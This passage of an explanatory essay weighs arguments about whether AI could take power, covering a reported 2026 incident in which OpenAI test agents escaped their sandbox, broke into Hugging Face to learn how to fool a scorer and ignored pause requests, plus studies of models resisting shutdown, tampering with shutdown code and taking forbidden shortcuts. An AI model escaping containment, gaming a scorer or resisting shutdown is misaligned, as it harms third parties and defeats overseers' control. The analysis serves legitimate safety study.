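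A system might have all these skills and still gain little power, because other things matter at least as much. Whitby and Oliver, who proposed the test of motive, means and opportunity, raise this objection against Warwick in a section of their paper titled *The supposed inevitability of robot domination*. They point out that the most intelligent and knowledgeable people have never ruled human societies, and suggest that academics who equate intelligence with power are flattering themselves.

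This defeats Warwick's argument, in which superior intelligence leads to rule almost by definition. It weakens Karnofsky's less, because his relies on numbers, money and coordination and doesn't require the machines to be cleverer than people. The comparison with clever people is also imperfect, because a brilliant physicist can't make a million copies of herself. Still, Whitby and Oliver have found a gap, because much power comes from holding an office, from the law, or from the loyalty of people who have known each other for years. Skill at planning doesn't entitle anyone to command an army, so a machine would have to pay, deceive or threaten the people who do command one.

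Whitby and Oliver also repeat Perri 6's point that knowledge of the real world is extremely expensive to acquire. People learn how a particular ministry or factory works by spending years in it, and much of what they learn is never written down. One reply is that developers pay for a model's training only once, and every copy then has the knowledge. This works for knowledge that somebody has put into text, but less well for local knowledge, which goes out of date, and for manual skill.

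Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, developed the distinction between intelligence and power further in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They divide intelligence into capability and power, where power is roughly the ability to change one's surroundings (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI. In a later guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, they describe a long causal chain between a more capable model and any effect on society, and hold that the risks arise when people deploy the system. On this view, even a highly intelligent system is fairly harmless unless someone connects it to something like a bank account or a power grid.

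Karnofsky has two replies. The first is that people will probably connect the system anyway, since that is how they will make money from it. The second, which was speculation in 2022, is that the system might take access that nobody gave it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, using a set of 898 exercises called ExploitGym. The company intended each AI agent to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed-off virtual computer with no internet access. Its models had never solved 198 of the exercises before the test, and some of these may have no solution, but agents that got stuck on them rarely gave up. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents left messages for each other on an internal server meant for installing software, and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet.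 They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they ran their own code on dozens of servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. Afterwards they gained full administrator control of a research cluster on OpenAI's own network.

Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that, of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched, about 1,200 used the message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active.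 Some agents risked failing their own exercise by running experiments so that the others could learn from the results.

METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, not to steal the answers. They already had a way to produce the answers, which had taken them less than four hours, according to Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2026). But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had solved each exercise in the intended way. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

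Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was behaving somewhat cautiously. The agents' recorded reasoning looks less innocent. One agent noted that attacking an outside company was arguably unauthorised and risky, then weighed this against the goal of finding a solution. But Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, even though they worked hard to fool the scorer. These findings are limited because the investigators had far too much material to read and gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR itself calls often unreliable.

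The break-in supports the claims that AI systems can match skilled people at technical work, at least in computer security, and that they can act through networks. It also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor, since the agents had more power than OpenAI had meant to allow. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that OpenAI's choices mattered a great deal. The company had told the agents to hack, reduced their safeguards and given them a server connected to the internet.

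The incident is weaker evidence that such systems could acquire destructive means. The agents obtained data, credentials and the use of other people's computers. They did not obtain, or look for, anything they could have used to harm the public on a large scale. The systems Karnofsky describes need a safe base of their own, and stolen access is a poor substitute because the owner can revoke it.

### Tests on simulated networks

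Repeated tests can show how reliably a model carries out an attack, which a single incident can't. In one test run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, from initial scouting to complete takeover. AISI estimates this would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average.

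AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed the first simulation in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts. The second simulation focuses on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment, so it is closer to a test of controlling infrastructure than the first.

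In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were well ahead of even that trend. AISI doesn't know whether they mark a new trend or a single jump.

Like the break-in, this evidence supports the claims about technical skill and acting through networks, but it shows almost nothing about whether defenders would fail, because there were none. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is watching for it, and it isn't penalised for setting off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems and says it cannot tell how the model would do against well-defended ones. Some sceptics think Anthropic exaggerated the model's abilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber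 capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions their argument that GPT-5.5 does as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. This is a fair complaint about Anthropic's publicity, but Mythos Preview's skills are no less worrying if another model shares them.

A company can switch off a model that exists only on its own servers. But developers release the weights of some models, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run a copy, and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that open models were about seven months behind the leading ones on the 32-step attack. One long run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model. However, AISI cautions that its comparison does not predict whether open models will match the recent jump by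 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### Persuading people to help

A machine that relies on human helpers has to persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four preregistered experiments involving almost 7,000 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model or a person, and rated it again. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. These debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They had chosen the topics, had three weeks' notice and were competing for a top prize of £1,000. The models also moved opinions 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

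In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more than people who had chatted about something unrelated, and those who talked to the model gave about 21p more. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

According to Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayanan and Kapoor thought superhuman leaps in persuasion were unlikely because some tasks contain a lot of error that nobody can remove. The experiments are evidence against this view, though a difference of a few points on a scale is perhaps too small to call a leap. The models seem to have won by making more factual claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers held a model to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised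 against it. Whether the claims were true hardly mattered, and participants were largely unable to tell.

These results strongly support the claim that AI systems can match skilled people at persuasion, at least by text. They offer some support for the claim that such systems could raise money and recruit helpers. But most people approve of giving to a children's charity, and participants who did so gave only a few pence from money they had received minutes earlier. Persuading someone to do that is very different from persuading them to rent a building or break the law for a machine.

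The effects also faded. After five to ten months, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the donation experiment, the researchers could detect no effect on a new decision about four and a half months later. A machine would have to keep persuading its helpers, and each conversation would give them another chance to report it. Hackenburg and colleagues add that a persuasive system may be unable to reach its targets because platforms check who their users are, and that few people outside a paid survey will give a stranger 14 minutes of attention.

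### A laboratory trial with beginners

A different difficulty is that Yudkowsky and Soares's assistants in the biology laboratory must be able to do the work as well as willing. Experts have worried that language models could guide untrained people through dangerous procedures, since the best models outperform specialists on written tests of biological knowledge. In a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such knowledge carries over to practice.

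In the summer of 2025, researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of tasks that resembled a procedure for making viruses. Everyone could search the internet, and about half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Participants received no training in the techniques. Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

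With only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. People with language models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that the models made success less likely.

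The trial weakens the claim that a machine could acquire destructive means through human helpers, at least when the helpers are beginners. It is also good evidence for Perri 6's point that practical knowledge is hard to acquire. Most participants failed despite having an excellent adviser, although the models often gave them the wrong materials for one of the tasks. The result may not hold for models released since mid-2025, and it matters less for a machine that recruits trained biologists. But such experts would know exactly what they were being asked to do, which would make them harder to deceive.

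### Whether defenders would stop it

The claim that defenders would fail is the hardest to test, because the test requires a defender who is trying to succeed. In July 2026 there were two such defenders.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand its significance. OpenAI rebuilt the server, which happened to wipe the board, and resumed the tests. By 8 July the agents had set up a new board, and OpenAI did not discover what they were doing until an alert on 19 July.

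Hugging Face did better, although the agents had got in. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible, and had already revoked the stolen credentials when OpenAI contacted it to ask for this (Willison 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). So an ordinary company can notice such an attack within days. However, these agents had made little effort to hide from people, and the ones Karnofsky describes would try hard to.

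In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI claims that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. If so, the remedy is mostly to use those guardrails in internal tests too. But OpenAI was assessing its own safeguards, and did so after the event.

Karnofsky expected warning signs of this kind but doubted they would help much, because revolutions also have warning signs and can still turn into open fighting very quickly. One of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The attack did lead OpenAI to quarantine the model mainly responsible, delay some of its largest training runs and tighten its security.

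Defenders can also use AI. AISI spent two weeks using leading models to search a test version of its own research platform for weaknesses, and fixed several, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. Anthropic launched an effort worth more than $100 million to secure critical software when it announced Mythos Preview. Defenders who find a flaw first can fix it before anyone exploits it, but they have to find nearly all the flaws because an attacker needs only a few.

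Andrew had raised a similar point against Warwick, arguing that rebellious machines would have to fight people helped by loyal machines. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power between many AI systems gives people no protection if the systems cooperate with each other and have goals that differ from people's. That is true, but he assumes that there would be no loyal machines, or too few to matter.

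The agents of July 2026 make the assumption somewhat easier to believe. They cooperated across separate exercises without being told to, and when one paused over whether to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face, another posted an order to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline. But nearly all of them were copies of one model, stuck on the same kind of exercise and trying to fool the same scorer. Even so, they got in each other's way, and some ignored requests to pause. Rival companies' systems, working for different owners on unrelated tasks, would have much less reason to combine against people unless their training had given them a common goal.

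## Whether a machine would have a reason to harm people

Karnofsky asked his readers to assume that machines would try to overthrow humanity. Many scientists who study minds think this assumption is the weakest part of the fear, because they see no reason why a machine would want power over anybody. Most researchers who take the danger seriously agree that a machine would not want power for its own sake, but they argue that it might seek power to do the job people gave it.

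### The objection that only evolved creatures want to dominate

In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), an extract from his book *Enlightenment Now*, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that intelligence alone wouldn't give a machine a reason to harm people. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and says the goal has to come from somewhere else: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." Human intelligence came with goals such as beating rivals and gathering resources because it evolved through natural selection, which is competitive. Pinker says engineers don't have to copy those goals, and could just as easily build something like the shmoos, comic-strip creatures so obliging that they cook themselves for people's dinner. He compares the fear of clever machines to a fear that jet planes, which already outfly eagles, will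 one day carry off cattle.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued much the same in a 2019 article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They argued that intelligence alone does not produce a wish to dominate, any more than horns do. People confuse the two because intelligence helped individuals among our primate ancestors to dominate others and have more offspring.

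Whitby and Oliver, in *The supposed inevitability of robot domination*, call motivation the most important thing that writers on robot takeovers leave out. They suspect that these writers project human motives onto machines without noticing. They also wonder why robots would make the great effort needed to rule people. Bryson and Kime make a similar argument in *Just an Artifact* (2011). They say people think of human intelligence as the only kind and, because humans crave power, assume that any other intelligent system would too. Their counterexample is the chess computer Deep Blue. A human champion may play for the feeling of power, but Deep Blue's program represented nothing about power or society, except perhaps in the values it gave to chess pieces.

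Rao, in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, goes further and dismisses the idea that AI poses a special danger as philosophical nonsense. He argues that people take traits they barely understand in themselves, such as consciousness and intentionality, and imagine a machine with a "super" version of them. He thinks this could make sense only if there were something it is like to be the machine, as there is for a bat, and he denies that this is true of the systems companies are building now. He still accepts ordinary engineering risks, including drones that kill more efficiently than guns.

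The objection succeeds against Warwick's gladiators and the armies of film, because becoming clever would not make a machine cruel or ambitious. But people do a great deal of harm without wishing to dominate, and a machine could too. A builder who drains a pond harms the frogs without having anything against them. Bryson and Kime themselves mention Internet worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer and have disabled machines around the world by using up their processing time. They point out that a worm intends this no more than a bomb intends to destroy a city, and conclude that the real danger is careless or malicious people. That is true of worms, but it would be less true of a system that worked out for itself which steps would advance its task.

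### Omohundro's chess robot and Russell's coffee robot

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, gave the first well-known version of the reply in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He considers a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. Unless its designers take precautions, he argues, it will resist being turned off, because it can't win games while it is off. It will try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources, because more computing power will make it better at chess. It will also protect its goal from alteration, since it would win less often if it cared about something else. Omohundro calls these tendencies drives, by which he means only that they will appear unless somebody counteracts them. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes his reasoning by saying that such intermediate goals make an agent more likely to achieve its goal later.

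Nick Bostrom generalised the point in 2012 as instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will have the same intermediate goals. His list, as *Institutional AI* (2026) reports it, contains preserving oneself, keeping one's present goals, improving one's own thinking, and acquiring better technology and resources. It doesn't include hatred or a wish to rule. Bostrom combined this with his orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Pinker's distinction between being smart and wanting something is nearly the same claim. He and Bostrom therefore agree that intelligence doesn't supply goals, but disagree about what a very capable machine would do with a goal that sounds harmless.

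In Scientific American, Stuart Russell argues that a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere. It has this incentive even though nobody has given it a wish to survive, because it cannot fetch the coffee once it is switched off.

Pinker considers a version of this argument in which a machine follows its instructions so literally that it wrecks everything else. He calls it self-refuting because it assumes that people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine would be foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and that a machine clever enough to rewire brains would be too stupid to understand a simple request. The second objection conflicts with his own premise that goals are separate from intelligence. If they are, a machine could fully understand what people meant and still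 not be guided by it, just as a salesman may understand that a customer wants honest advice without giving it. Pinker answers that balancing conflicting goals is part of intelligence, but a machine can only balance the goals it has.

His better argument is that engineers develop and test machines gradually, so a badly chosen goal will probably show up first in a system too weak to do much damage. This is reassuring as long as the tests themselves are safe, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

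### The coffee robot in numbers

A small calculation makes the incentive exact. Suppose that delivering the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, failing to deliver it is worth 0, and nothing else matters to it at all. There is a 10 per cent chance that somebody will switch the robot off on the way. It can prevent this by disabling the switch, which costs 0.01 in time and effort. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect

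0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90.

If it disables the switch, it is certain to deliver the coffee, and can expect

1 − 0.01 = 0.99.

A robot that picks the higher number disables the switch whenever the chance of a shutdown is greater than what it would lose by preventing one. The calculation includes no fear of death and no opinion about people, and its result does not depend on the answer to Rao's question of whether there is anything it is like to be the robot.

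Small changes to the example reverse the result:

| Change to the example | Leave the switch | Disable the switch |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| The chance of a shutdown is 0.5 per cent | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| Disabling the switch costs 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| The robot has already delivered the coffee | 0 | −0.01 |
| A shutdown is worth 1, the same as success | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| The robot thinks a shutdown would prevent harm worth −2 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

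Designers can penalise a robot for disabling its off switch, but the penalty has to cover every way of preventing a shutdown, or the robot may leave the switch intact and lock the door to the room. In an online debate with Russell in 2019, LeCun said that a robot sent to fetch coffee loses its instinct for self-preservation once it has delivered the coffee. He is right about a single cup, but a robot told to keep an office supplied with coffee never finishes, and many of the jobs that companies would most like to automate are of this kind.

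Making a shutdown as valuable as success also works, but only within limits. In this example, the robot leaves the switch alone if a shutdown is worth at least 0.90. If a shutdown is worth more than 1, the robot gains more from being shut down than from fetching coffee, so it has a reason to provoke someone into pressing the switch. Even at exactly 1, it has no reason to keep the switch in working order.

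The last row of the table is Russell's own proposal. He would build machines whose only purpose is to realise human values, but which are uncertain what those values are and learn about them from what people choose. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that fetching the coffee would do harm worth −2, perhaps because a child is in the way. It also believes that a person will see this and switch it off in exactly those cases. Leaving the switch alone is still worth 0.90. Disabling it is now worth

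0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) − 0.01 = 0.69,

because the robot would sometimes carry on and do the harm. The robot benefits from the switch, and this stays true however small the harm is.

That result depends on the person knowing better than the robot. If half the shutdowns would be mistakes and the harm were only −0.5, disabling the switch would be worth 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−0.5) − 0.01 = 0.915, and the robot would disable it. A robot that became certain of what people want would also lose its reason to defer to them. Russell therefore says that the machine must never become completely certain, but this is harder to guarantee in a trained system than to assume in an example.

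His remark about killing people goes further than the numbers justify. The robot gains at most 0.10 by preventing a shutdown, so it will choose the method that gives up the least value, which will rarely be murder. Suppose it instead tried to overpower everyone who might reach the switch, again giving up 0.01, and that failure would mean no coffee. The attempt would have to succeed more than 91 per cent of the time to be better than leaving the switch alone. A weak machine therefore has a good reason to obey. But if the chance of a shutdown were 90 per cent, an attempt with a 12 per cent chance of success would be worth making. The incentive to fight is greatest for a machine that is powerful enough to win or that expects to lose everything otherwise.

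### Counting outcomes

The coffee robot is a single case, and a critic could say Russell chose it to suit his conclusion. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to show that the incentive holds for most goals. Their theorems concern an idealised agent that always makes the best choice for its goal, but ten outcomes are enough to illustrate the idea behind them.

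Suppose a robot can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose any of nine others. Suppose also that each of the ten outcomes has a value drawn at random from the same distribution. Each is equally likely to have the highest value, so a robot that aims for the best outcome will stay on in nine cases out of ten, even though nobody gave it a preference for being on.

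Turner and colleagues reach this kind of result by symmetry. For any assignment of values in which being off is best, swapping the value of being off with that of each of the nine other outcomes in turn produces nine assignments in which staying on is best. Goals that favour staying on therefore outnumber goals that favour being off by nine to one. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of the nine other outcomes is worth 0.9 on average, compared with 0.5 for being off.

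The preference for staying on depends on a free choice among the nine. If chance alone picked one of them, staying on would be worth 0.5 on average, the same as being off. Turner and colleagues use "power" to mean roughly this ability to reach many different outcomes. A robot with many options doesn't necessarily have power over people, and the theorem doesn't show that it would take power from them.

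The argument's main weakness as a prediction is that it assumes random goals. Developers do not choose a model's values at random. If they reward a model for stopping when told to, they deliberately raise the value of the one outcome in which it shuts down, so counting the other outcomes shows very little. A trained system may also care about more than one thing. If it gives some weight to obedience, honesty and the people nearby, it has many reasons not to disable its off switch. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár replied in 2023 that training leaves some room for chance, since many different goals would have earned the same rewards. They proved that an agent which picks up one of these goals at random will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. But their proof assumes that training selects among those goals more or less at random, which is much of what the critics dispute.

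In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random, and uses decision theory to work out which choices it would favour. He finds less convergence than Bostrom expected. The agent would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and give it more choices later. He finds no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as gathering resources. One reason to expect this is that random desires may favour a world with fewer resources, or without the agent, as readily as the opposite. Gallow concludes that these biases support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

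David Thorstad, also a philosopher, examines several such theorems in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* and finds that they fall well short of establishing a danger to humanity. Even if power would be useful to an agent, the agent may not pursue it, and an agent that does pursue it may not go so far that humanity permanently loses control. The coffee robot, for example, gains from disabling a switch but would need a 91 per cent chance of success before it tried to overpower anyone.

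Gallow and Thorstad have good answers to the claim that building a capable machine leads to catastrophe by default. Their arguments are much weaker against Russell's example of a robot told to fetch coffee. That example requires only one goal, a likely interruption and an easy way to prevent it, so it doesn't depend on counting possible goals. Experiments can test whether real systems behave like the coffee robot, which depends on how developers have trained them.

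### Whether current models resist being switched off

In February 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI, described a test in which it put a language model in control of a real robot dog and told the model to patrol a room. The model saw through the dog's camera and issued commands to move. Pressing a large red button in the room, labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", would turn the robot off at its next action. When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes prevented the shutdown, for instance by changing the robot's shutdown code.

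According to Palisade Research's *Technical Report*, the model resisted shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. With only ten physical trials, the true rate for the robot could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so the two results do not conflict. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown made resistance less common but did not eliminate it in simulation. The trials show that a model given a physical task and access to its own controls can behave as Russell predicted, but not why it does so.

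The obvious rival explanation is that the model's instructions conflicted. Someone told it to patrol, then someone pressed a button that would end the patrol, and the model had to guess which mattered more. Palisade had earlier reported that models sabotaged a shutdown to finish a set of maths problems. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) notes that follow-up analysis suggested ambiguous instructions and the exact wording of the prompt explained much of that behaviour. A model may also suspect that the setup is a puzzle and conclude that it is meant to get round the shutdown.

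These explanations count against an innate will to live, but less clearly against instrumental convergence. A model that blocks a shutdown to finish its patrol is doing what the coffee robot does, whoever gave it the goal. The remedy, however, depends on where the goal comes from. If it comes from the instructions, people can add one saying that shutdown takes priority, but that may not be enough if the goal comes from training.

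Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, removed some of the ambiguity by letting models check who was asking. They took records of programming tasks, inserted a request to stop into each, and recorded what the model did next. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or verify the signature on the request. Seven current models went through 63,000 tests. They failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on one set of tasks, 3.6 per cent on another, and 1.4 per cent on records of real developers' work. The highest rate for a single model was 11.7 per cent, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the second set. GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3 per cent on all three.

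In 61 per cent of the failures on real developers' work, the model had verified the signature and confirmed that the request was genuine, but carried on anyway. The models' stated reasons were mostly mundane, such as doubts about the request, the importance of the task, or a fix that was nearly complete. One model, told to stop because its budget had almost run out, took this as a reason to hurry. On all three sets, models resisted least when the request said that the task had been cancelled. The coffee calculation would predict this, because a cancelled task leaves nothing to protect, whereas a model that valued its own survival would have no reason to resist less.

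When the models couldn't check signatures, resistance rose sharply for most of them, to 47.5 per cent for Qwen and from zero to 23 per cent for Fable 5 on the second set of tasks. But some of this may be healthy suspicion. When Biyani and colleagues hid a false shutdown order in files the models read while working, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed it in 26 of 32 cases and Qwen in none. A robot that obeyed a false order to stop while holding up a patient would also be unsafe.

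*Instrumental Choices* tested whether usefulness drives such behaviour. It gave ten models routine computing jobs, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade. In one job, the model had to keep an online service running despite a budget shortfall, and could take another team's credits without the finance department's approval. In others, it could tamper with controls that were about to shut a machine down. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent.

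When the researchers blocked the official procedure, so that only the shortcut could finish the job, models took the shortcut in 37 of 210 runs, up from 4 of 210. Models took a permitted shortcut far less often when it was useless than when it was useful. Telling a model that success was critical made no difference. We would expect these results if models take forbidden steps because those steps work.

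However, two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of the cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had none. Faced with the blocked budget procedure, GPT-5.5 reported the remaining shortfall and left the job unfinished. So a capable model can have a goal, see a forbidden way to reach it and decline, which is evidence against any claim that competence alone brings these drives. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that their results do not by themselves confirm the instrumental convergence thesis, and they found no direct evidence that models were planning strategically against their users. *SysAdmin* (2026), a similar test, also found power-seeking to be rare, at 1.82 per cent of tasks before correction for errors by the AI judge.

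A test with several agents produced a much higher figure. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* reports that Amelie Knecht and colleagues tested 17 models in September 2026 to see whether one AI agent would interfere when another was being shut down. Agents interfered in 38.3 per cent of runs, against 8.4 per cent in control experiments, and did so more often when the shutdown was harder to reverse. As before, telling them not to interfere reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Self-preservation in the strict sense cannot explain why an agent would protect a different agent. It may have needed the other agent to finish its work, or it may have been imitating the loyalty people show one another.

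Imitation is a serious possibility that complicates Pinker's argument. Language models did not evolve, but they learned from text written by people, who did. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) reports that longer prompts increased the language of self-preservation in 10 of 12 models, and attributes this to the pleading and fear that recur in human writing about survival. A model might therefore pick up something like an evolved motive from that text. However, talking about survival is easier than acting to secure it, and nobody has shown how often such talk leads to action.

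Researchers interpret the evidence differently. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, attributes the behaviour to goals combined with tools and awareness of the situation, rather than to a survival instinct. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) is more cautious, rating the evidence for self-preservation as positive but weak, partly because one prominent study of 16 models gave them no way to preserve their goals except harmful action. On that view, the experiments cannot yet show whether the behaviour comes from an instrumental motive or from habits that the scenario triggers.

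The tests also leave out the cases that matter most for a takeover. Biyani and colleagues examined only goals that the models received during the test, so their low rates are weak evidence about misaligned goals acquired in training. The tests would also have counted a model as fully compliant if it talked its operator out of ever asking for a shutdown. Even a low rate can produce many cases when people use a system constantly, since 1 per cent of a million sessions is 10,000.

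### A motive without resentment

Unlike Radius in *R.U.R.*, the coffee robot has no attitude to people, and would treat a person reaching for its off switch as it would a jammed door. Skynet's motive is closer to the robot's, since it fights to stay switched on, but it does so only after becoming self-aware. A machine can have an instrumental motive without self-awareness, as soon as it has a goal, an obstacle and enough competence to recognise that the obstacle is in the way. That motive gives it no reason to harm people who neither threaten its goal nor have anything it could use.

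A danger that comes from a machine's goal is easier to deal with than resentment in one way and harder in another. Setting the robots free might have placated Radius, but it would do nothing about a robot whose only goal is to deliver coffee. Changing that goal would help, and engineers can at least try to do so. But the danger may be harder to notice. Hatred would probably show in other ways before it became dangerous, while a machine that resists interruption in order to complete its task may seem to be doing its job well until somebody tries to switch it off.

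## How far machines depend on human hands

A machine that resists shutdown so that it can finish its work also needs electricity, spare parts and somebody to fit them, and at present people provide all three. The coffee robot's reasoning implies that such a machine should stop anyone who tries to switch it off but protect the people who run the power station. Sceptics find this dependence reassuring, because machines that could not do without people would die out soon after them, the fate facing Čapek's robots.

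### Lee's regress of repair robots

In a 2014 article for Vox, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee argued that machines depend on people for energy, raw materials and repair, and probably always will, according to Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014). Engineers might build robots to look after the other machines, but those robots would be "fantastically complex" and would need still more robots to service them, and so on without end. Living things avoid this regress because evolution began with the cell, which is fairly simple and copies itself, while robots have no equivalent.

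The regress is less damaging than it looks. Robots of one kind can repair each other, much as surgeons can operate on surgeons, so each link in the chain does not require a new and more complex machine. What matters is how much labour the upkeep takes. Suppose that keeping one robot at work takes the labour of r robots, counting repairs, spare parts, power and eventual replacement. Those r robots need upkeep too, which takes another r × r robots, and so on. For each robot doing useful work, the total is

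1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r), as long as r is less than 1.

If r is 0.2, the total is 1.25 robots, and if r is 0.9, it is 10. A finite number of robots can therefore carry out an endless chain of repairs. If r is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and no number of robots could maintain themselves. Lee's objection still holds if complicated robots break down so often, and take so long to mend, that upkeep uses up all their labour. That may well be true of today's robots but not of later ones.

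Lee's more recent arguments are mostly about upkeep. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 exchange in the magazine *Asterisk*, Lee and Ajeya Cotra debate when machines could manage without people. Cotra, whose estimates Karnofsky used to count copies, now works at METR. Lee describes a robot that works for a week and then has to go back to the factory because a motor in its elbow has worn out. A human body can work for decades in all sorts of conditions, and a cut finger heals by itself. But Lee no longer considers the problem nearly insoluble, and thinks enough clever AI systems would probably solve it.

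### What the dependence would prevent

Even if machines go on needing people, this does not protect people from every danger. A system might do great harm or hold power while still relying on human labour, though it would have to manage without that labour to outlast humanity.

A computer system could do great harm without any robots. A warning computer could help start a nuclear war, and an AI agent could attack a power grid over a network. A machine that depended on people to keep it running would have a reason to avoid such disasters if its goal required it to survive. But that dependence gives no protection against a machine that makes a mistake, or one whose goal does not require it to survive, such as a system that needs power only until it finishes a task.

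To hold power, a system needs somebody to do its physical work, but people can do that, as they do for dictators. In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Lee's best argument here is about how a system would get power in the first place. He points out that governments and large companies already control the essential resources and will not want to give them up. Like Whitby and Oliver, he also notes that brilliant people rarely rule, citing the scientists who helped the Allies win the Second World War. These are good reasons to doubt that a clever system could take over from nothing, but they are less reassuring about a system that people have already put in charge of factories and budgets.

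To outlast humanity, machines would need to be self-sufficient, meaning able to maintain, power and reproduce themselves without human labour. Cotra notes that if machines killed everyone before reaching this point, they would cause their own collapse too.

### Two forecasts of self-sufficiency

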